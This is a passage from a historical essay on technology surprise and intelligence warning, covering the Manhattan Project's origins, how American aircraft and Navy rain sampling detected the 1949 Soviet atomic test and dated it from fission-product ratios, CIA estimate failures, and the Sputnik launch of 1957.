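Historians disagree about how much the letter contributed. The Nuclear Museum says it was vital and notes that Roosevelt quickly set up a committee in response. Wellerstein (2014) argues in *A bomb without Einstein* that the United States might have built the bomb at about the same time without it. He writes that by early 1941 the committee had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to come soon, and that the push for a real programme came from Britain. The order of events supports him, since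 Bush took the British estimate to Roosevelt four weeks before Compton's report was ready. The committee did pay for early graphite work, however, and Briggs asked for the outside review that brought Compton in.

Einstein's letter had a sponsor who could reach the president, but it gave officials no numbers to plan with, and Roosevelt passed the problem to a committee with hardly any money. The MAUD committee supplied a weight, a cost and a date. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, its members also had high credibility with Bush, Conant and Roosevelt. Bush led an organization that could award contracts. By then, physicists also had better measurements of uranium-235, and the United States was closer to war. Because all these things differed at once, comparing the two warnings cannot show which mattered most.

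The British estimates were useful despite their errors. One pound was much too little, and the Americans dropped the first uranium bomb about nineteen months after the date the British had given for its material. But the estimates were close enough for officials, who mainly needed to know whether a bomb would weigh as much as a ship's cargo or fit in an aircraft, and whether it could be ready in time for the war.

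### What the Soviet Union noticed

Szilard's group also tried to stop the publication of fission research. In spring 1939 leading American and British physicists agreed to withhold papers, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, and publication continued for about another year. In spring 1940 American scientists set up a voluntary system in which journal editors sent doubtful papers to a committee. Smyth judged the system very successful, but it also gave readers abroad a clue, because they could see that publication in a busy field had dropped off.

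The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov was one such reader. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron to set it off. Americans did not respond to the discovery, and Igor Golovin, a Soviet contemporary of Flyorov, later said that this silence helped convince Soviet scientists that the United States was developing a bomb. Ptak, a science bookseller, quotes the remark from a book by the American physicist Herbert York. In 1942 Flyorov, by then an army lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and found no new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research.

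The missing papers also had an innocent explanation. War work had absorbed most American physicists and, as Smyth notes, cut paper submissions almost to nothing. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 for the same reason. The gap in the journals was therefore ambiguous, like the Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor. Silence from fission researchers alone would be much stronger evidence than silence across all of physics.

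Flyorov was right about the secrecy, but he could not tell from it how large the project was. American censorship began when the government had spent only a few thousand dollars, and journals would have published about as little in 1940 if the committee had never gone further.

Soviet agents could supply information that was missing from the journals. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, reports that Britain and the United States were working on a fission weapon arrived shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Until then, the Soviet view had been that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. *Bomb geographies* describes the Western efforts as massive, but the American effort was not yet massive at that time.

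Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, distrusted the reports. According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, he thought the West might be luring the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. His doubts eased as material came in from John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow, and later from a source inside the British bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, the best known of the Soviet Union's scientific spies, was a German refugee who had worked with Peierls in Birmingham.

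Flyorov's evidence and the agents' reports were largely independent. A double agent could have planted a document, but could hardly have kept fission research out of the American journals. According to Scientific Russia's anniversary article, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed the Western work. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books remarks that it is unclear whether his letter alone would have made a difference. An earlier warning had failed. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had proposed military work on atomic energy, but leading Moscow scientists were sceptical.

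The Soviet Union moved slowly despite good intelligence. Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, roughly a year and a half after the first reports. In September 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still appealing to Beria for more support. Stalin made the bomb a high-priority industrial project only after Hiroshima, when he set up a Special Committee on 20 August 1945, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. His government had by then known about the Western work for about four years.

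### Finding out that Germany had no bomb

According to the Nuclear Museum, some in the American effort believed that Germany had a two-year head start and might have a usable weapon by 1942 or 1943. The fear persisted into February 1944, when Szilard wrote in his notes, *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, that the Americans had been far ahead of other countries in 1939 and had presumably lost that lead since. But by the end of 1942, the Germans had already decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued research but never built an industrial programme.

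It is hard to tell from outside that a rival has given up. Germany's remaining research still needed uranium and physicists, so most of the signs that Frisch and Peierls had listed could persist without a bomb project. The MAUD committee knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, a reactor material that the committee judged to be of little use for a wartime bomb. But it could not tell whether the Germans had reached the same conclusion and turned to uranium-235. Finding out required a source inside the programme or access to its papers.

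General Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb project, backed a mission code-named Alsos to find out whether Germany had an atomic bomb or was close to building one. Its scientists and intelligence officers followed the Allied armies into Europe, seizing documents and equipment and detaining scientists. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, traced German nuclear research to the university at Strasbourg and reached the city in November 1944, just behind the troops. The captured scientists would not talk, but Goudsmit found a large collection of papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg, and read it with a colleague, according to HistoryNet. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. The Allies confirmed this when they reached the nuclear research sites in Germany in spring 1945.

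The Allies took about two years to recognize that Germany had given up on a bomb, and Goudsmit reached his conclusion five years after Sachs had gone to the White House. The original warning was right that German scientists were working on uranium, but it was a false alarm about a German bomb. Acting on it in 1941 was still reasonable, because nobody could rule out such a bomb and the first steps cost little compared with the possible loss. Einstein later said he would "have never lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail.

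German scientists made the opposite mistake about the Americans. In August 1945 the British were holding Heisenberg and several colleagues at Farm Hall, a house in England, and secretly recording them. The transcripts in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) show that the prisoners were incredulous when they heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg doubted that the bomb had anything to do with atoms and suggested that an American amateur had bluffed the government. The Germans had found the task too hard and seem to have assumed that the Americans would too, an error known as mirror-imaging.

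### The Franck Report's forecast

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the American government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, scientists in Chicago who disagreed, including Szilard, set out their case in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They wanted a demonstration of the bomb before any attack on a city, and international control of atomic energy.

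The Franck Report based its case partly on a forecast that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the United States kept working intensively (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). Franck's group reasoned that scientists abroad already knew the basic facts, and that a race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration.

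Stalin set up his Special Committee two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and 23 days after the bombing. If "overcoming the head start" means exploding a bomb, the test came about three weeks after the latest date forecast. In 1948, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. Other parts of the Franck Report were less precise. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) notes that the scientists also wrote that other countries might have bombs "within ten years". An official who planned on that figure would have been badly surprised in 1949. The forecast may also have been partly lucky, because the scientists based it on what scientists in other countries already knew, while Soviet scientists also had stolen documents to help them.

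Officials ignored the report, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). It included numbers and had distinguished signatories, but the Interim Committee had already made its recommendation, and the scientists were using their forecast to argue that the committee should reverse it.

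## The Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the aircraft that caught its debris

The Franck Report had estimated that other countries would need three or four years to build a bomb. By April 1947, more than a year and a half later, the American government had no system for detecting a foreign atomic test. Lewis Strauss, a former banker who had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of the American nuclear programme, discovered this when he asked James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, about it. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* (2006), Forrestal was incredulous and said, "Hell! We must be doing it!" A few phone calls established that nobody was monitoring for foreign tests.

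### Building the network

Few officials thought the matter urgent. Leslie Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, both believed the Soviet Union was a decade away from a bomb, and naval intelligence gave 1952 as the earliest date. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, three scientists who worked on the Navy's side of the problem, report these views in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* and credit Strauss with getting the military to act.

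General Hoyt Vandenberg, then head of central intelligence, had raised the question before Strauss, according to Northrup and Rock's insider account, published in the CIA's classified journal in 1966. Vandenberg asked Groves about suitable instruments in September 1946. Groves did not reply until the end of December, when he said that instruments were practicable but needed development. In June 1947 Vandenberg's successor, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, estimated that a working system would take two years. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, called that unacceptable, but the estimate proved about right, with routine flights beginning 22 months later.

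Strauss put pressure on Forrestal by warning that if the armed services refused the job, the Commission would take it on and have to ask Congress for aircraft, and Congress would then learn that nobody had been watching. On 16 September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, gave the job to the Army Air Force, which became a separate service two days later. The Air Force set up a secret office, AFOAT-1, to run what became the Atomic Energy Detection System. Northrup and Rock point out that Eisenhower's directive came with no money and no priority.

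Many experts doubted that a Soviet test could be detected. In December 1947 an advisory panel under Oppenheimer expressed "grave doubts" that the necessary techniques and instruments existed or could exist. Oppenheimer thought that a bomb exploding high in the air would leave particles too few and too small to catch. In March 1948 Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a small Boston company called Tracerlab, worked most of a night on the problem and calculated that the hot vapour would condense into particles large enough to trap. Henriques had a commercial interest in the answer, because Tracerlab hoped to sell the Air Force both instruments and staff.

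The Air Force could check his calculation almost at once, because the United States was about to test three bombs at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll, in the Sandstone series. The Air Force's *Report of Operation FITZWILLIAM* gives the operation's aim as testing all available equipment that might detect a distant atomic explosion. Gordin (2009), in *To Catch a Bug*, lists 466 air-sampling flights, along with seismometers, more than twenty acoustic sensors, and two teams that watched the Moon in case it reflected the flash.

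Most of these methods worked badly. Seismometers more than 500 miles away missed the largest explosion, equal to 49,000 tons of TNT, and the operation's director thought there was only about an even chance of telling a large explosion from an earthquake. Acoustic sensors detected the same explosion from 1,700 miles away but detected an 18,000-ton explosion from only 1,000 miles, too short a range to cover the Soviet interior. Filters on aircraft worked much better, catching debris as far away as the Azores, about halfway around the world.

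AFOAT-1 asked for about $30 million for research and development. On the advice of a committee that Oppenheimer chaired, the Defense Department's Research and Development Board agreed to fund only work on debris and on distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. The budget fell to $12 million, then $6 million. By April 1949 the Air Force was flying two routine missions a day from Alaska, one to the North Pole and back and the other to Japan. It used WB-29s, B-29 bombers converted for weather observation, whose weather work already required long flights over the region. The interim network also used the Army's acoustic stations and the Coast and Geodetic Survey's seismic stations, but the Air Force had not yet combined these methods into one system.

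The Navy had found a much cheaper way to collect debris. Early in 1948, scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington noticed that a radiation detector on their roof gave higher readings when it rained. Rain washes dust out of the air, and to recover that dust they borrowed a method from the city waterworks, which added aluminium sulphate to its reservoir to form flakes that carried fine particles to the bottom. To test the method, Luther Lockhart treated 2,500 gallons of old rainwater from cisterns in the Virgin Islands. The five gallons of sludge that settled out contained fission products from the Sandstone tests, in the expected proportions.

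The Navy also checked water near the Soviet Union for fission products. In July 1948 the chemist Jack Kane sampled ponds in the Aleutian Islands and at Kodiak, Alaska, and found none. Friedman and colleagues took this to mean that the Soviet Union had not exploded a nuclear device in the open air for several years. By April 1949 the Navy was collecting rain from special aluminium roofs at Kodiak and in Washington. It asked for $80,000 to build a network of rain-collection stations.

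### Alert 112

Each WB-29 carried 9-by-22-inch sheets of filter paper in a holder outside the fuselage. Every three hours the crew depressurized the aircraft at about 18,000 feet and put in a new sheet. Nobody had told the crew what the paper was for. After landing, technicians held the paper to a Geiger counter, and a reading above a set threshold counted as an alert.

The first 111 alerts had natural causes, such as volcanic eruptions and earthquakes, according to Burr. Northrup and Rock write that some of the aircraft also caused confusion, because they had flown through debris from the American tests at Eniwetok and remained contaminated enough to register radioactivity after every flight.

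On 1 August 1949 AFOAT-1 lowered its alert threshold from 100 counts a minute to 50. The Soviet Union exploded its bomb four weeks later, on 29 August, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. On 3 September a WB-29 flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson in Alaska, and two of its filters gave readings of 85 and 153 counts a minute. The higher reading would have raised an alert even under the old threshold.

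The news reached AFOAT-1's analysis centre in Washington that evening, at the start of a holiday weekend. A chart from Friday's intelligence briefing was still there, with 1951 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb and 1953 as the most likely. The filter took three days to reach Tracerlab's laboratory in Berkeley, California, on ordinary flights. Meanwhile, the technicians in Alaska kept measuring it, and analysts in Washington plotted how quickly the radioactivity declined. As they added measurements, the curve looked more and more like that of fresh fission products.

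By Monday, AFOAT-1 had much stronger samples. A filter from an aircraft from Guam gave more than 1,000 counts a minute. Between 3 and 16 September the Air Force made 92 special flights, ranging from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. The flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of which gave over 1,000 counts a minute.

Tracerlab telephoned at half past three in the morning on 7 September to report barium and cerium, and called again before nine to report molybdenum. The amounts were far too large for a natural event, according to Gordin. Two days later Hillenkoetter sent Truman a cautious memorandum, *Report of Surveilance* (1949), with four possible explanations:

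- an atomic explosion in Asia
- a volcano in Asia or in the islands north of Japan, where intelligence reports indicated activity on 2 September
- radioactive gas from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, carried out over the Pacific and back again
- waste or an explosion at a Soviet atomic plant

Hillenkoetter didn't mention Tracerlab's results, which already counted heavily against the volcano.

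By then the cloud had crossed the United States and was over the Atlantic. On 10 September American officials told the British that it was about to pass north of Scotland, and the Royal Air Force sent up special flights. These flights collected samples about 20 times as radioactive as any that British filters had caught from the Sandstone tests. Burr notes that the next routine British flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed important evidence.

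The Navy's air monitor in Washington also gave a positive reading on 10 September, and its technicians collected the next rain three days later. Rain samples from Kodiak gave tens of thousands of counts a minute. The Air Force had sent the Navy one of its filters to analyse, but the chemists set it aside because it gave only a few counts. If the aircraft had missed the cloud, the Navy would probably have found it by the middle of the month. Friedman and colleagues praise a system they helped to design, but the dates support their assessment. The same detectors had given no positive reading during an Air Force alert in mid-August, which turned out to be false.

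### How debris gives a date

The dating works by comparing two fission products that decay at different rates. Barium-140 has a half-life of 12.8 days, meaning that half of it decays in that time. Zirconium-95 has a half-life of 64 days. As the barium disappears faster, the ratio of barium atoms to zirconium atoms falls steadily after the explosion. If R₀ is the ratio at the moment of the explosion and R is the ratio t days later, then

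R = R₀ × (½)^(t/12.8 − t/64) = R₀ × (½)^(t/16)

The ratio therefore halves every 16 days. After ten days it is (½)^0.625, or about 65 per cent, of its starting value. A chemist who knows R₀ from earlier tests and measures R can turn the formula round to find the age:

t = 16 × log₂(R₀ ÷ R)

A filter catches only a tiny fraction of the debris, but this doesn't matter as long as it catches the same fraction of both elements. The chemist counts decays instead of atoms, then multiplies each count by the half-life to get the relative number of atoms.

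An error of 5 per cent in the ratio shifts the date by a little over a day. Molybdenum-99, which has a half-life of 2.75 days, gives a more precise date while any of it is left. Its ratio to barium-140 halves every three and a half days, so the same 5 per cent error shifts the date by only about six hours.

Using several elements also helps distinguish a bomb from a reactor accident. A bomb creates all its fission products in an instant, so every pair of elements gives the same age. A reactor makes them continuously, so the long-lived ones build up and different pairs give different ages. If a reactor exploded after running steadily for a year, the barium–zirconium ratio of the fresh debris would give an age of about 37 days, while the molybdenum–barium ratio would give about 8 days. Tracerlab called the calculated ages "radioactive birthdays" and accepted a sample as bomb debris only if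 they all agreed.

The laboratories dated the explosion with varying precision. Los Alamos put the age of its samples at a month or less, and the Navy thought the explosion had probably happened no earlier than 24 August. AFOAT-1's report gave a range of 27 to 30 August. Invention & Technology credits Tracerlab with a date of midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, which was an hour off. That accuracy would require a molybdenum–barium ratio accurate to better than 1 per cent, so Tracerlab was probably also lucky.

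Gordin writes that until the mid-1950s officials believed the test had taken place on 27 August, rather than on Tracerlab's date, because they had combined the chemistry with a reconstruction of the weather. Meteorologists worked backwards from when and where aircraft had met the cloud. They had no reliable wind measurements for its first few days over the Soviet Union, so they calculated the wind from air pressure and the Earth's rotation, and the result could be wrong by 25 per cent in either direction. Their maps of possible locations stretched from 35° to 170° east, almost the full width of the country.

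AFOAT-1 already had better evidence in its acoustic records, but it found nothing when it checked them in September 1949. Analysts later looked more closely and found weak signals from two stations, which apparently fixed the site to within 100 miles and the time to within ten minutes. The signals were too faint to raise an alarm, but analysts could pick them out once they knew roughly when to look.

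### What kind of bomb it was

The debris also revealed the bomb's design. Plutonium and uranium-235 split into somewhat different mixtures of fragments, and the mixture in the samples pointed to plutonium. Navy chemists later recovered some of the plutonium from the Kodiak rain. It gave off about ten alpha particles a minute, and their tracks in photographic emulsion were the right length for plutonium. Northrup and Rock add that the proportions of the plutonium isotopes indicated an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

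Neptunium-239 forms after uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, so a large amount of it in the debris means that a lot of ordinary uranium was close to the explosion. Tracerlab had not yet calibrated its measurements for neptunium, so Los Alamos irradiated a sample for the calibration over the weekend of 10 September. The results suggested a plutonium core inside a heavy uranium shell, as in the bomb the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

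The Soviet Union had largely copied the American design, as this resemblance might have suggested. But there are only a few ways to build a first bomb, and the CIA was slow to conclude that the design had been copied. Steury cites a report from July 1950, months after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, in which the agency still denied that spying on the American project had helped the Soviet Union.

### From the laboratory to the White House

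By 14 September, according to a senior scientist at the Atomic Energy Commission, 95 per cent of the experts working on the data were convinced that a bomb had exploded. The officials in charge of the research budget evidently did not know this. A study panel had recommended giving the detection programme $1.7 million less than it had already committed, and by 16 September the Research and Development Board had ordered a stop to further spending. AFOAT-1 persuaded the board's chairman to reverse the order.

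Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, chaired a panel of experts that reviewed the evidence. Oppenheimer, one of its members, had earlier called the detection programme "nonsense". The panel heard from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the Navy and the British. On 20 September it wrote that the evidence was consistent with a bomb similar in composition to the one the United States tested in New Mexico in 1945.

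Accounts differ by a day on when Truman learned of the panel's conclusion. Invention & Technology gives 20 September, while Lynch (2019), in *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test*, gives 21 September. The Air Force's formal letter to the secretary of defense is also hard to date. Burr gave 22 September in 2009, but a later listing of *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1949) describes it as undated and from about the 21st. The president therefore probably knew before the formal letter went out, but the overall lag is about three weeks on any of these dates.

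On 23 September officials met Truman's press secretary to settle the text and timing of an announcement. In Northrup and Rock's account, someone recommended waiting a few days for more complete chemical results, but after a telephone call the press secretary said that a rumour of the test would spread within an hour and that the statement had to be released at once. According to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019), Truman announced the test because the White House wanted to get ahead of any Soviet boasting.

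In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), Truman revealed only that there was evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks", not how the government knew. The Soviet leaders, who had not known that anyone could detect their test, did not admit to it and suggested that they had had the bomb since 1947. Spies at the British embassy in Washington later told them how the Americans had detected the test.

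### The estimates that failed

Truman also said that his government had always taken the probability of a foreign bomb into account. That was true, but the government had been planning on a later date.

| Date of estimate | When the first Soviet bomb would come |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| 15 December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
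| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

Steury observes that the CIA's estimates became more precise but less accurate as analysts did more work on them. Groves and Truman were even further off. According to War on the Rocks, Groves had predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, and Truman had thought it would never build one. The British did better with a forecast of January 1951, based on much the same reasoning about uranium as the Americans used.

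The worst-case estimate from June 1947 was only about four months too late. The analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the United States had first run in December 1942, and that it would then move at the American pace. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test, which put the first Soviet test in January 1950. The American timetable was a reasonable guide to how fast a determined government could build a bomb, but it failed as a forecast because the analysts treated this pace as a limit and set their best guess years later.

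They did so mainly because of uranium ore. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade deposits, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little uranium of its own. Analysts also assumed that export controls were keeping equipment out. In his *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Hillenkoetter told Truman the CIA had heard that the highest Soviet authority was "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" in the summer of 1947. That report may well have been accurate, but such concern could also have led the Soviet leadership to send the project more money and people.

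Evidence of a much larger programme came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the plant volunteered that it had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium a day and sending it to the Soviet Union. Very pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and Lowenhaupt recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that his intelligence section had been waiting for such a lead. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much calcium.

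The source was good, and the analysts could check his information. Wartime aerial photographs confirmed his production figures, and laboratory tests showed the calcium was pure enough to make uranium metal. In July 1947 he supplied shipping documents for three railway wagons bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist who had been there for a job interview, had already reported that the plant was processing uranium on a production scale. The calcium was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

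In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors, but that known Soviet uranium reserves could not support such a project. They kept their estimate of the reserves, but Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. Lowenhaupt blamed the mistake on hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, many of them scientists, were more comfortable with hard data than with reports from spies. Prewar surveys looked like hard data, but they covered only what geologists had found before the war, and the Soviet Union had been searching for uranium since.

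Undetected espionage also contributed to the error, but it can account for only part of it. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the first test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two or three years before the CIA's most probable date.

The CIA's estimating office also paid little attention to the Soviet bomb, devoting none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 to the subject. Its analysts were busy with the Berlin blockade and a possible communist election victory in Italy, which seemed more pressing. Secrecy may also have contributed to their most embarrassing paper, the estimate of 20 September. Hillenkoetter had told Truman in a memorandum on 9 September that an atomic explosion was possible, but he gave it "extremely limited distribution", so the analysts may not have seen it.

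### Congress and the response

Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter on 29 September of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence" in estimating the Soviet bomb, and blamed the reliance on geology. But Hillenkoetter told a secret hearing of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 17 October, "I don't think we were taken by surprise," and defended the estimate as only a few months off.

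The committee's chairman, Brian McMahon, then read aloud from that year's estimates, which gave a date of mid-1953. Senator Eugene Milliken said the country had not had an adequate organization and that Hillenkoetter gave him no assurance it would get one. Representative Chester Holifield was more forgiving, saying that nobody could order intelligence from Russia like groceries. Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviet Union could have hit on the best way to build a bomb without help, and Hillenkoetter answered that Soviet science was very good. The British arrested Fuchs a few months later. The CIA broke up its estimating office at the end of 1950, after the office had also failed to foresee the Korean War.

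The test had larger effects on American weapons policy. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met on 29 and 30 October to consider whether the Commission was doing enough for the country's defence, and reported on the hydrogen bomb. It had powerful opponents and nobody yet knew how to build it, but Truman announced early in 1950 that the Commission would pursue it. In April, NSC 68, an interagency paper, called for a massive increase in military spending. The Soviet bomb and the communist victory in China were among the reasons for these decisions.

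The Air Force now overestimated Soviet capability, the opposite of the CIA's mistake. On 5 October it estimated that the Soviet Union could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States and bring its aircraft home, and could reach targets further east on one-way flights. According to Burr, the Soviet Union could have delivered only a few bombs even at the end of 1951, and large-scale production started in 1953.

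## Sputnik, 1957, and the missile gap that followed

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. Sputnik was an aluminium ball of about 185 pounds that circled the Earth roughly every 100 minutes, sending out a radio beep. It was easy to detect because the Soviet government announced the launch, and the CIA gave President Dwight Eisenhower a report the next day. The CIA had been expecting a Soviet satellite for about two years, but the launch surprised the American public and caused something close to panic.

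A test six weeks before Sputnik was harder to confirm. On 21 August the same type of rocket had flown as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon able to carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. The Soviet news agency announced the flight on 26 August. When a congressional committee asked about it three days later, the CIA's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny the claim. On 18 September analysts concluded in a special estimate that the Soviet Union had probably tested two such missiles. The event lag was four weeks, a week longer than for the atomic bomb in 1949.

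### The warning record

Soviet scientists talked openly about satellites. In October 1954 an international meeting in Rome called for satellite launches during the International Geophysical Year, a joint programme of earth science running from July 1957 to December 1958. The White House announced in July 1955 that the United States would launch one, and the Soviet Union soon said it would too.

The first formal forecast came that December in the CIA's *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs* (1955). Analysts thought the Soviet Union could orbit a "relatively uninstrumented" satellite by 1958 and would try to do so as early as possible, mainly for the psychological effect. They did not expect a satellite that could collect and transmit scientific data until 1963. In March 1957, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957) gave that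 same year as a possible date for a satellite able to gather scientific information, six years earlier than the previous forecast. Accounts of the CIA's success, such as VOA's *Declassified Documents Say US Knew Sputnik Was Soon to Orbit* (2017), tend to quote the 1958 date and leave out the 1963 one.

The CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence revised its view more often than the formal estimates did.

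| Date | Who | When a Soviet satellite could or would come |
|---|---|---|
| September 1954 | Richard Bissell, assistant to the CIA's director | Feasible within three years |
| December 1955 | National Intelligence Estimate | By 1958 |
| January 1956 | Office of Scientific Intelligence | Late 1956 or early 1957, if the Soviets spared no effort |
| October 1956 | Office of Scientific Intelligence | Early 1957 |
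| March 1957 | National Intelligence Estimate | During 1957 |
| 27 June 1957 | Office of Scientific Intelligence | Possibly early in the Geophysical Year |
| 17 July 1957 | A Soviet scientist, quoted in a CIA report | September or October 1957 |

Bissell's 1954 forecast was off by ten days, though he was judging what was feasible, not predicting what the Soviets would do. A Soviet delegate remarked that American radar would spot the satellite within minutes, and analysts wrongly inferred that it would be launched from Kapustin Yar, the older Soviet missile range. Sputnik went up from Tyuratam, a newer range further east. The analysts also expected the Soviets to launch 12 to 14 satellites, but the programme had four. No estimate gave the satellite's weight, and in January 1957 the CIA told the National Security Council that it had no firm information on size.

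The CIA now overstates what it knew about the timing of the launch. On its website, it writes that its scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. The office's article of 27 June had a title about preparations for an "early launching", but it added that official Soviet announcements had revealed nothing new. On 5 July the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told the Defense Department that the evidence was too sketchy to put a probability on any date. The July report of a launch in September or October was correct, but it was a single remark by one scientist. At the end of September another Soviet scientist said the satellite was still undergoing tests, which suggested that a launch was not close.

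Eloise Page, who worked in a CIA unit that collected scientific intelligence, said in an interview years later that by May 1957 her unit had Sputnik's launch angle and a launch window of 20 September to 4 October. By her account, Colonel Jack White, who chaired the committee that could have circulated this, refused because it came from the Soviets and he didn't believe them. Page bet him a case of champagne and won. The earliest surviving report that gives those months is from July, so she may have misremembered the dates in her unit's favour. If she was broadly right, the CIA had advance warning and one sceptical official kept it from policymakers.

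### Did anyone fail?

The CIA has concluded that Sputnik stunned the public and the press but not policymakers or the intelligence agencies. The agency was assessing its own performance, and it published this conclusion alongside documents it had released for the sixtieth anniversary. But the forecasts do predate the launch, and *The spooks and the Sputniks* (The Space Review, 2007), by a writer outside the agency, also concludes that Sputnik was not a strategic surprise to the CIA.

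People inside the CIA were more modest about their Sputnik forecast at the time. A 1958 review of the agency's estimates noted that analysts had said the Soviets *could* orbit a satellite in 1957, and were very proud when it happened, but had never predicted that the Soviets *would*. Herbert Scoville, who ran the scientific office, told trainees in 1961 that his staff had guessed right without hard facts but had not conveyed the message well enough for anyone to act on it.

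More facts would probably not have changed Eisenhower's mind. His advisers had repeatedly warned him about the public reaction. In January 1955, according to VOA, Dulles wrote to the defense secretary that the first country to launch a satellite would gain "incalculable international prestige and recognition". In May, the National Security Council's policy paper mentioned the psychological benefits of being first, and Nelson Rockefeller, one of the president's assistants, called the satellite effort a race the country could not afford to lose.

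Eisenhower chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket for the satellite project, even though the Army's proposal used an existing rocket and could have been ready a year sooner. Vanguard promised a better scientific instrument and kept the project separate from the military missiles, which he considered more urgent. He also wanted to use a scientific satellite to establish that satellites could pass freely over other countries, which would later matter for spy satellites.

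A warning still counts if the recipient understands it and accepts the risk. In many of Betts's cases, leaders did not believe an attack was coming, whereas Eisenhower expected the satellite but thought it would matter little. By the definition used here, Sputnik was not a technology surprise to his government, whose plans allowed for it. He misjudged American voters, and foreign intelligence could not have corrected that mistake.

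He could have prepared them, though, by saying that the government expected a Soviet satellite. This would have given away very little, since Soviet scientists were telling their own press that summer that a launch was months away. Even Congress knew less than the CIA later implied. Senator Richard Russell said the agency had kept senior members fully informed, but in a memorandum of January 1958 the CIA counted eight committee briefings on Soviet missiles in 1956–57 and found no record that any had covered the satellite estimate.

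### The response of 1957–1958

At a press conference on 9 October, Eisenhower said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but few believed him. He had good reason to be calm, since photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, suggested that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles. The flights were secret, and when Dulles advised him in November to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, he refused.

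The United States first tried to launch a satellite in response in December, but the rocket blew up on the launch pad. The Army launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, and a Vanguard reached orbit in March. In February the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund ambitious military technology, starting with space. Congress created a civilian space agency, NASA, in July, and in September passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. People now use "Sputnik moment" to describe any rival's breakthrough that shocks the public.

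The launch also changed how people judged Soviet missiles. Senator Stuart Symington, who had long argued that the Soviets were ahead, wanted a special session of Congress and a missile "czar". A panel of experts told Dulles that American experience with ballistic missiles lagged the Soviet Union's by two to three years. The CIA set up a missile task force, and analysts who had struggled to get attention now received more requests for briefings. After the bomb and the satellite, officials would have found it hard to defend low estimates of Soviet technology.

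### From two satellites to 500 missiles

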